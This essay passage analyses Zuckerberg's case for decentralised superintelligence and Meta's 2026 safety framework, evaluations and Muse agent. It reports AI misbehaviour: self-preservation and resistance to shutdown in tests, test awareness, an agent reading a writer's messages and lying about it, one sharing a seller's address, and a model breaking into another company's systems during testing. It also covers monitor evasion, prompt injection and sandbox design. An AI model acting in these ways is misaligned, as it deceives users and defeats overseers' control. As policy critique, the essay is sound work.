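A 2% share of the world's computing power is not large for a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1,583,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Meta Superintelligence Labs 996,000. Epoch AI also estimates that the two laboratories together had roughly 15% of the world's computing power. That implies a world total of about 17 million, so a 2% share would be about 340,000, a third of what Meta's laboratory was using. These estimates have wide margins of error, but all five developers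 in the comparison were probably above 2%.

Zuckerberg considers two remedies. One is that several laboratories reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems check one another. He doubts that anyone can count on those systems being benevolent, so he prefers the other remedy, in which companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals. The table works out both, with an 80% share standing in for the significant majority:

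| Situation | Self-improving systems | Everyone else | Share held by self-improving systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system with 2% of the computers | 2 × 100 = 200 | 98 | 67% |
| Three rival systems with 2% each | 6 × 100 = 600 | 94 | 86% |
| 20% for self-improvement and 80% for people, who don't get the gains | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 80 | 96% |
| The same split, but people get the gains too | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 80 × 100 = 8,000 | 20% |

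In the second row, each system has about 29%, so none has a majority, but people together direct only 14% of the total. The third row shows that a majority of the computers isn't enough, because the outcome depends on how soon, if ever, the improvements reach the agents that people use.

Zuckerberg partly answers this elsewhere, where he writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months. The remedy therefore depends on slow improvement and fast copying. If one system has 2% of the computers, everyone else together stays ahead until it is 49 times as efficient as they are, which takes about five and a half doublings. If its efficiency doubles every year, the others have more than five years to catch up. If it doubles every month, they have five and a half months, and the system's owner may choose not to publish the method.

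Even the favourable last row includes every agent in the counterweight. Zuckerberg's own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. An agent doing that isn't monitoring a self-improving system in a data centre, and billions of agents with separate tasks may be unable to counter one system with a single plan. But a system with two-thirds of the world's machine intelligence would still need people, money or equipment to act on its conclusions, and its owner could cut its electricity unless the system prevented it.

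Zuckerberg writes little about what goals such a system would have. He says that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" pursuing its own goals, and that this isn't harmful in itself while people hold the balance of power. His argument that billions of users will have tested their agents doesn't apply here, because no user is testing the self-improving system. He proposes that laboratories monitor its objectives and "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. So in the case that worries him most, safety depends on competitors agreeing to hold back, even though he has explained why each of them would lose ground by doing so.

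### Who owns the computers?

In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) finds it ironic that Zuckerberg praises decentralisation when Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. Epoch AI put the share owned by the five (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic decide what runs on the computers they use, but they rent almost all of them, and the owners can raise the price or end the contract. The user of a personal agent is in an even weaker position, because the agent works only while a company keeps it running. Someone who runs an open model on a laptop is more independent, though a laptop can't run everything a data centre can.

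Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, observes that under the essay's remedy, technology companies would decide how to divide computing power between self-improvement and everyone's goals. She proposes rules like those American law has long applied to other concentrated networks, such as a duty to serve customers without discrimination. Such rules would fit Zuckerberg's thesis rather well, because a balance of power that favours individuals is more secure if they have a right to computing power, and he offers them only a company's commitment.

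Yank-Jacobs has two further objections. The first is that under Zuckerberg's plan everyone, "good, evil, or ambivalent", would carry something like a machine god in their pocket. The second is that competition between laboratories can make all of them less careful, though it may well stop any one from dominating. If Meta gains ground by putting speed and scale ahead of safeguards, companies that commit to safety risk falling behind.

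Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Brendan Luyt questions Zuckerberg's assumptions that someone can simply give "everyone" access to superintelligence and that broad access is good for humanity. Luyt recalls that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries on similar grounds. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. People there could in principle have answered it on the same platform, but that didn't contain it. A social network isn't a superintelligent agent, but the case gives reason to doubt that equal access to a tool makes groups equally powerful.

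Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. One family imposed a brutal peace while it had nearly all the dragons, but a ruinous civil war followed once two sides had them. Newton points out that nobody in the story proposes giving every citizen a dragon to make people safer. He mainly objects that Zuckerberg has turned safety into a question of who has the power, when developers still can't reliably control the systems they build.

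### The danger Zuckerberg is right about

Zuckerberg can reply that the alternative is also frightening. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. No outsider could then check the strongest system, and the 2% calculation shows how much one owner might gain. Newton agrees that concentrated AI power is terrifying, and his story of the dragons is not a case for monopoly.

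A government could be as dangerous as a company. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers have always had to avoid antagonising their own police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or let others overthrow the government. A state with automated forces wouldn't face that constraint, and with good enough surveillance it could stop a protest before it began. Anyone who wants to restrict advanced AI to a few trusted parties has to explain what would keep them trustworthy.

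Restricting access also harms those left out. The early access that Mosk studied excluded independent researchers, who sell the flaws they find to software companies, and every firm in China and Russia. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that a country can lose its access to frontier AI through another state's export decision while its adversaries keep theirs. Zuckerberg isn't consistent about this, however. He wants to keep export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories, so he favors a balance of power among individuals and companies but wants America and its allies to stay ahead of other countries.

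Masnick (2026), in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, agrees with Zuckerberg about centralisation but calls him the last person to trust with the solution. The danger of one dominant owner is a strong reason to want several independent developers and open models, and to want courts and voters who can constrain them all, but it isn't a reason to release every capability to everyone on the same day. Legal help can go to everybody at once. Tools for finding software flaws could go to defenders first, and help with designing a pathogen may never be safe to distribute.

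### LeCun's good AI against bad AI

The balance of power is the main idea that Zuckerberg and LeCun share, and LeCun argued for it first. In his 2024 interview with Fridman, he predicted that people would get nearly everything they read online through AI assistants. He argued that a few companies should therefore not control all the assistants, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. He wanted open models that communities and businesses could adapt, and he considered the concentration of power in proprietary AI a bigger danger than any other that people raised.

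He also expected AI to protect people from AI. A system that tried to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's own assistant, which would be just as clever and work rather like a spam filter. If a system went rogue, good systems would police it. In 2019 he had similarly told Russell that a machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would win.

LeCun and Zuckerberg differ over what the many assistants should have in common. LeCun wants guardrails inside every machine, which makes rivalry between machines a second line of defence. Zuckerberg gives legal and safety boundaries half a sentence, so rivalry is his main defence. LeCun also wants variety among the people who build and adapt the assistants, which would reduce the risk of a shared blind spot. Zuckerberg would welcome that too, but much of the variety he promises comes from users who give different goals to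 the same company's agent.

LeCun's claim about the defending machine depended on it having similar computing resources. He can assume it will because he expects progress to be gradual, with no sudden leap by one system. If he is right, rival systems will stay close in strength and the defending machines will be strong enough. Zuckerberg has described how the condition could fail, since the defending machines might have all of the other 98 units and face a system with 200.

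## 2025 to 2026: What restrains Meta's models and its Muse agent in practice

Meta has written rules for the worst harms its models could do, and it tests each new model against them. Since September 2026 it has also offered the public a personal agent, Muse, which it confines with software built around the model. These safeguards differ from both LeCun's idea that engineers will correct bad guardrails and Zuckerberg's idea that rival agents will check one another.

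### Rules for catastrophes

Meta published its first set of rules, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model reached the upper thresholds mainly if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta described. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, called this standard narrow and ambiguous. A model had to have every capability a threat required, so one that helped with a single important step could fall outside the rules. The Center added that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow the rules.

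On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now counts as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which means being a material factor in it. This meets much of the objection, because a model can now count even if attackers could have managed without it. But Meta also changed what follows when a model reaches a threshold:

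| Risk before safeguards | Rule in 2025 | Rule since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

A mitigation is a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Meta can release a high-risk model once it has built and tested safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower. At the critical level, it must also restrict access to the model's weights, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Cost can therefore limit the protection of a critical-risk model, even though Meta attaches no such condition at the less dangerous high level.

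Meta launched Muse Spark, the first Muse model, one day after publishing the new rules (Fortune, 2026). It had judged the model high risk for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. The old rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release". But the old threshold for high risk was also harder to reach, and Muse Spark might have counted as moderate under it, so these facts don't prove that Meta rewrote the rule to release the model. Release now depends on how well the safeguards work, which makes the standard for safeguards very important.

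As an example of that standard, Meta says a model should respond safely to at least 80% of the dangerous biological requests in one test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. A safeguard could therefore pass even if it failed against those tricks up to 60% of the time. Muse Spark responded safely to 98% of the requests made without these tricks.

The framework covers only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta leaves slower and smaller harms to its other review processes. An agent's lie to a landlord is far too minor for the framework to cover. The framework therefore supplies the "legal and safety boundaries" in Zuckerberg's definition of alignment only for the most extreme harms.

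### Testing for loss of control

The 2026 framework added loss of control to the risks Meta assesses. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world. This is close to the danger Russell described in 2019, which LeCun thought competent designers would avoid.

Meta concentrates on two ways control could fail. Meta could lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. It could also lose the ability to monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to appear harmless to them.

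The assessment starts with fairly simple tests of whether the model can reliably finish programming tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately do worse on a safety test when testers prompt it to, or carry out a conflicting side task without spoiling its main one. A model that passes any of these gets harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer who improves AI at Meta.

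A model may be able to deceive people without tending to, so Meta also measures tendencies. As example limits, it says capable models should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, and take harmful actions at most 50% of the time on Agentic Misalignment, a test of models working as agents. These limits are very loose, since a model could meet both while failing to be honest in six cases out of ten and doing harm in half of the agent scenarios. Meta says the limits may change as its methods improve and that it weighs them alongside other evidence.

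Meta has not yet set formal thresholds for two further dangers, because it considers the methods for measuring them too immature. The first is that people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose the ability to oversee it, much as Kulveit and colleagues feared. The second is that a model escapes containment, for example by copying its own weights elsewhere or acquiring money and computing power to pursue its objectives.

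### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. With safeguards in place, Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower in every area. The report also compares Muse Spark with leading models of the time on behaviour that matters for a personal assistant:

| What the test measured | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
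|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 11.8% |
| Flattery or undue agreement | 62.9% | 47.6% | 51.9% | 65.6% |
| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Compliance with harmful multi-step requests | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Attacks through hidden instructions that succeeded | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
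| Personal details revealed in at least one unsuitable context | 78.3% | 5.1% | 82.9% | 24.9% |

Muse Spark was honest in conversation and didn't cheat, but it did much worse as an agent. It scored 47.7% on the Agentic Misalignment test, only 2.3 points below Meta's example limit, while two rival models did no harm.

Meta says the behaviour it saw in controlled settings included self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued. Muse Spark never went through natural selection, which LeCun and Zador saw as the source of such drives. It may have imitated people and fictional robots in its training text, or it may have worked out that it couldn't finish a task after a shutdown. A single score can't separate these explanations. The two zeros do give LeCun some support, since they suggest developers can train the behaviour away, at least in scenarios like these.

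The hidden instructions in the table are known as prompt injection. An attacker puts commands in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them as if they came from its user. If each of ten attempts had an independent 11.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 71%. At Claude's rate of 0.2%, it would be about 2%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that resists a trick once will often resist it again, but the gap is still large.

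In April Meta could reasonably treat these results as a warning for later, because its chatbot, Meta AI, couldn't act through a user's connected accounts. Meta called the section on agents "a forward-looking baseline". Five months later it launched an agent that could act through those accounts. Meta has trained newer models since April, so these figures show how large a problem it had to solve, but not how often Muse fails today.

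Two other results bear on Zuckerberg's target of an assistant that serves people's goals, which requires understanding what they want. When a user's stated request conflicted with their real intention, Muse Spark identified the intention 96.2% of the time, slightly more often than any rival. But the model was also among the worst for flattery, so it could understand what a user needed and still give a more agreeable answer. The finished product, Meta AI, did better on flattery than the bare model. In its slower reasoning mode, it scored 50.1%, close to Claude's score.

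### A model that notices the test

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. In Meta's own experiments, stated suspicions of being tested appeared in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% of samples from internal ones.

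A model that recognises when it is being tested could score well without being safe. Meta checked for this and found that test awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to launch. Test awareness was also close to zero on the internal tests of dangerous abilities, which Meta takes as a sign that those tests showed what the model could really do.

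Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that no test of behaviour alone could rule this out. Meta therefore relies partly on evidence that Muse Spark wasn't good enough at deception to do this. The model struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing its main task noticeably worse. That was sensible evidence about Muse Spark, but it will carry less weight with each more capable model.

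### "Our most aligned model to date"

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date" and promised to publish a full report with more safety evaluations soon. In the shorter model card, Meta wrote that it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower.

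"Most aligned" compares Muse Wonder only with Meta's earlier models, one of which acted harmfully in nearly half the Agentic Misalignment scenarios. Muse Wonder could be a real improvement on that model and still be less aligned than its rivals. The meaning of the phrase also depends on how Meta defines alignment. If being aligned means helping the user achieve a goal, then persistence is part of alignment, and Meta trained Muse Wonder to be persistent. Meta calls this ability Active Focus and describes the model as "trying alternative approaches, working through blockers".

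The model has to distinguish obstacles it should try to get past, such as a broken web form, from those it should leave alone, such as a locked account, a refusal from the other party or a safety check. Meta says that Muse Wonder asks for clarification when it needs to and checks in with the user before important actions. Meta also advises that a person confirm anything irreversible.

Meta also reports that the larger model does better on unfamiliar tasks than expected from its predecessor's results. It considers this important for personal agents, since nobody can anticipate every mix of goals and tools that users will give them. LeCun has long raised the same problem as an objection to fine-tuning, though Meta presents it more hopefully. Skill that carries over to new situations is useful, but caution has to carry over too, and a model could easily learn to transfer its skill better than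 its caution.

### What outsiders can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The paper appeared four months before Meta revised its framework, so the grades apply to the older version. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, so vague wording has more serious consequences than it did when the frameworks were purely voluntary.

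Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded Meta on openness the same month. Its *Meta Transparency Report* gave the company a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, including from public posts on Instagram and Facebook and people's interactions with Meta AI. The point is for disclosing the practice, regardless of what people think of it.

Neither exercise assesses the alignment target itself, which would require a specification. In the 2026 framework, Meta commits to publishing a "model spec" that describes how each leading model should behave, including its honesty, refusals, acceptance of being shut down and avoidance of coercive power-seeking. It also promises to test its models against the spec and publish the results. In April it was testing Muse Spark against an internal version. A public version would bring Zuckerberg's idea much closer to a target in Juggins's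 sense, because outsiders could look up whether an agent may mislead a landlord and then check whether it does.

### How Meta confines the Muse agent

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it an agent "Built for Everyone", though at first it was only for adults in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). People give it instructions in its own app or on WhatsApp. It can send an email or book a trip, and it can work for months on larger projects such as an exercise plan or a new business. Meta says it can also "negotiate on their behalf", so the woman looking for a flat could now hand the whole job to a real product.

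Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explained the design on launch day in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Sheasha wrote that staff had used the agent since early 2026, and that letting it run unattended in their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta therefore assumes that the agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes mislead it, and tries to limit the damage.

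Each user gets a separate computer in the cloud, which holds the user's data and has a browser and other tools. Meta divides this computer into two zones. The agent works in the inner zone, where it handles web pages, emails and other material that might contain an attack. The more sensitive services run in the outer zone, and an attacker who takes full control of the inner zone doesn't gain control of the outer one.

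The agent never sees the user's real passwords or other credentials. It can request actions that require them, but an attacker who takes over the agent can't simply make it reveal them. Everything the agent sends to the outside world passes through a component called the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of attack or serious danger.

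Meta also pays outsiders to find security flaws. Its programme offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, with up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Sums this large give researchers a good reason to report a flaw to Meta first.

### Limits around the model or inside the planner

LeCun would build guardrails into the score a machine uses to choose its plan, whereas Meta puts most of Muse's limits outside the model, where they take effect after the model has chosen an action.

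A barrier outside the model can hold even if training went wrong or an attacker has fooled the model, and engineers can change it without retraining anything. Sheasha describes Muse as an agent that builds its own tools and "edits itself", so it matters that the barriers are where it can't edit them. Meta has given a language model something like the immutable terms that LeCun said such a model had no place for. The Sentinel also resembles the hard check in the parking experiments, which worked far better than a penalty.

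But a barrier can only block an action, whereas a guardrail inside a planner can lead the planner to a better action. LeCun's delivery robot would compare its routes and take the slow one. With an outside check, the robot would set off on the fast route, get stopped, and have to replan. A persistent agent may then try variations until one gets past, the same weakness Byrnes found in planners that search for errors in their own scores. Meta's inspecting models are also learned, so they can misjudge an unusual case as easily as a learned guardrail can.

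The barriers also protect some people better than others. Suppose the woman wants the flat badly enough to accept a lie about the other family:

| Restraint on the agent | What it mainly protects | Would it stop the lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate computer | The user's data | No |
| Hidden credentials | The user's accounts | No |
| Sentinel | The user, and outside services | Only if it has a rule about what messages say |
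| The user's approval | The user's wishes | No, because she approves |
| Training in honesty | Anyone the agent deals with | Often, but not reliably |

The measures in the first three rows are sound security engineering for cases where someone has turned the agent against its user. They don't solve the family's problem, which is that the agent serves its user faithfully. An email to the landlord is an ordinary, authorised message, so only a judgement about whether it is true could stop it. For now that judgement comes mainly from the model's training, which LeCun considers the weakest place to put it.

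User approval also depends partly on training. Meta says that Muse Wonder checks in with the user before important actions while it works towards a goal. If the model doesn't identify an action as important, it may not request approval. If it describes the action inaccurately, the user will approve something different from what the model actually does.

### Failures since the launch

Within three weeks, Muse had arranged a Facebook Marketplace pickup without the seller knowing that anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that it had negotiated with the buyer, agreed on a price and shared the seller's address. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on approval the seller had already given.

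The second possibility is more interesting for the alignment target. Muse was achieving the seller's goal of selling the item. If he had ticked a box that let it handle the sale, every barrier worked as Meta intended, yet a stranger was still on the way to his house. He presumably also wanted to decide who gets his address, but he had never needed to tell a human helper that. To serve "a person's goals", an agent also has to know the goals that person hasn't stated.

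TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* describes a different kind of failure, in which Muse reportedly went through the writer's texts without consent and then lied about what it was doing. This is only one account, so it doesn't establish how common the behaviour is. But users can't supervise an agent that misleads them about its actions, so such failures undermine both approval as a safeguard and the scrutiny that Zuckerberg expects from billions of users.

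Other reports concern leaks and security:

- On 22 September Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, reported a flaw that Meta knew about but had not yet patched.
- On 20 October Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, reported that sensitive chat logs were open to the public, and that nobody needed hacking skills to see them.
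- On 24 November Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's chats.

New software often has security flaws, and it improves partly because outside researchers find them. These cases fit LeCun's picture of safety as repeated repair. But a patch can't undo the leak of a conversation about an illness, and a personal agent is useful because it holds so much of such private information.

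Some of that material is about people who never agreed to its use. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Muse could build up a memory of its users' friends, relatives and contacts, drawing on the 3.9 billion people who use Meta's services. A woman who tells Muse about her sister's divorce, so that it can suggest a kind message, has given Meta information about her sister. Even if Muse uses it entirely in the woman's interest, a target that counts only the user's goals gives the sister no say.

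### Ten million accounts

On 21 October Zuckerberg announced that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is fast for a product that asks for access to people's email. With that many users, a failure that affects one in 100,000 each month would affect about 100 people.

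The early figures give little support to Zuckerberg's argument from adoption. By the time he gave them, journalists had reported the unpatched flaw, the uninvited buyer and the exposed chats, but most people who signed up had had only a few weeks to examine anything. The number of accounts also shows very little about what their owners let the agent do, since someone who uses Muse to plan a Saturday run counts the same as someone who gives it access to a bank account.

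Subscriptions are one way for Meta to earn money from Muse. Meta says the agent's subscribers will get Muse Wonder first, and it plans to use the model to develop specialised models for everyone else later. It also sells developers access to Muse Wonder and offers the larger version to subscribers of its programming tool, Muse Code.

A subscription removes part of the conflict that advertising creates, because the agent's user is also the one paying for it. But at least for a while, the stronger model goes to those who can afford it, which weakens the rough equality that Zuckerberg's courtroom example depends on.

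### A break-in during a test

A few days before Zuckerberg published his essay, news came out that a Meta model had got into another company's computer systems during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) reported the incident, which Meta confirmed. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted the timing and collected reactions.

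Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and co-wrote the 2020 article on loyal assistants, said AI models had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and he called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open models. Lane thinks people need them for protection when AI can hack voting or benefits systems. But he said only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed.

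The break-in exposes a gap in Meta's rules. Under the framework, a cyberattack counts as catastrophic if it causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A model could enter a company's systems without causing either, and stay below the threshold. The break-in fits best under loss of containment, one of the two dangers for which Meta has set no formal threshold.

Testing is also when a model has the fewest restraints. Meta typically assesses dangerous abilities before it applies safeguards, and it may use a version trained not to refuse anything, with good tools and ample computing power. This is the right way to discover what a model can do, but it means the test environment's isolation may be all that keeps the model from reaching the rest of the internet. Muse's users have the protection of two zones, hidden credentials and a Sentinel. A model under test needs confinement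 at least as strong, because it may have no trained reluctance to cause harm.

Better sandboxes, LeCun's remedy for such incidents, would surely help, but Aguirre asks what happens when the model is better than the sandbox's engineers at finding ways out. Meta's framework requires the company to update a model's safety report promptly after a major incident, so it has at least committed to explaining such failures publicly.

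### Who can stop a release

Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and its Director of Alignment and Risk have the main say over whether a model is safe enough to release. They decide which threshold the model has reached, and can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Legal, policy and risk teams review the evidence, and they took part throughout for Muse Spark. But the director reports to Wang, who also runs the division that builds the models.

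The arrangement is awkward because, if a rival is about to launch something better, Wang is both the person under the most pressure to ship and the person who can say no. He may well be a careful judge, and his public worry about self-improving AI suggests that he takes the danger seriously. In LeCun's comparison with aircraft, however, an agency outside the manufacturer has to approve a new engine.

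Meta's board has a more distant role. According to Meta, it "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". The framework doesn't require the board to approve the thresholds, the safeguards or the release of any model. Since Zuckerberg controls the company, a board vote might not restrain him much, but people who don't work for Wang would see the reasons for a decision.

The people bound by the rules can also change them. Wang and the director confirm each new version, which Meta then publishes with a justification for the changes. This openness is valuable because it is how outsiders know that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" after 14 months. LeCun wanted guardrails that the machine could not alter, but for Meta the more pressing question is how easily the company can change its own rules.

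In April 2026, Meta was still developing a procedure for employees to report anonymously when they think the company has broken the rules. Meta promises to protect people from retaliation if they report in good faith. Reports will go to its internal governance team, the director and Wang, so a complaint that Wang approved a model too early will also go to him.
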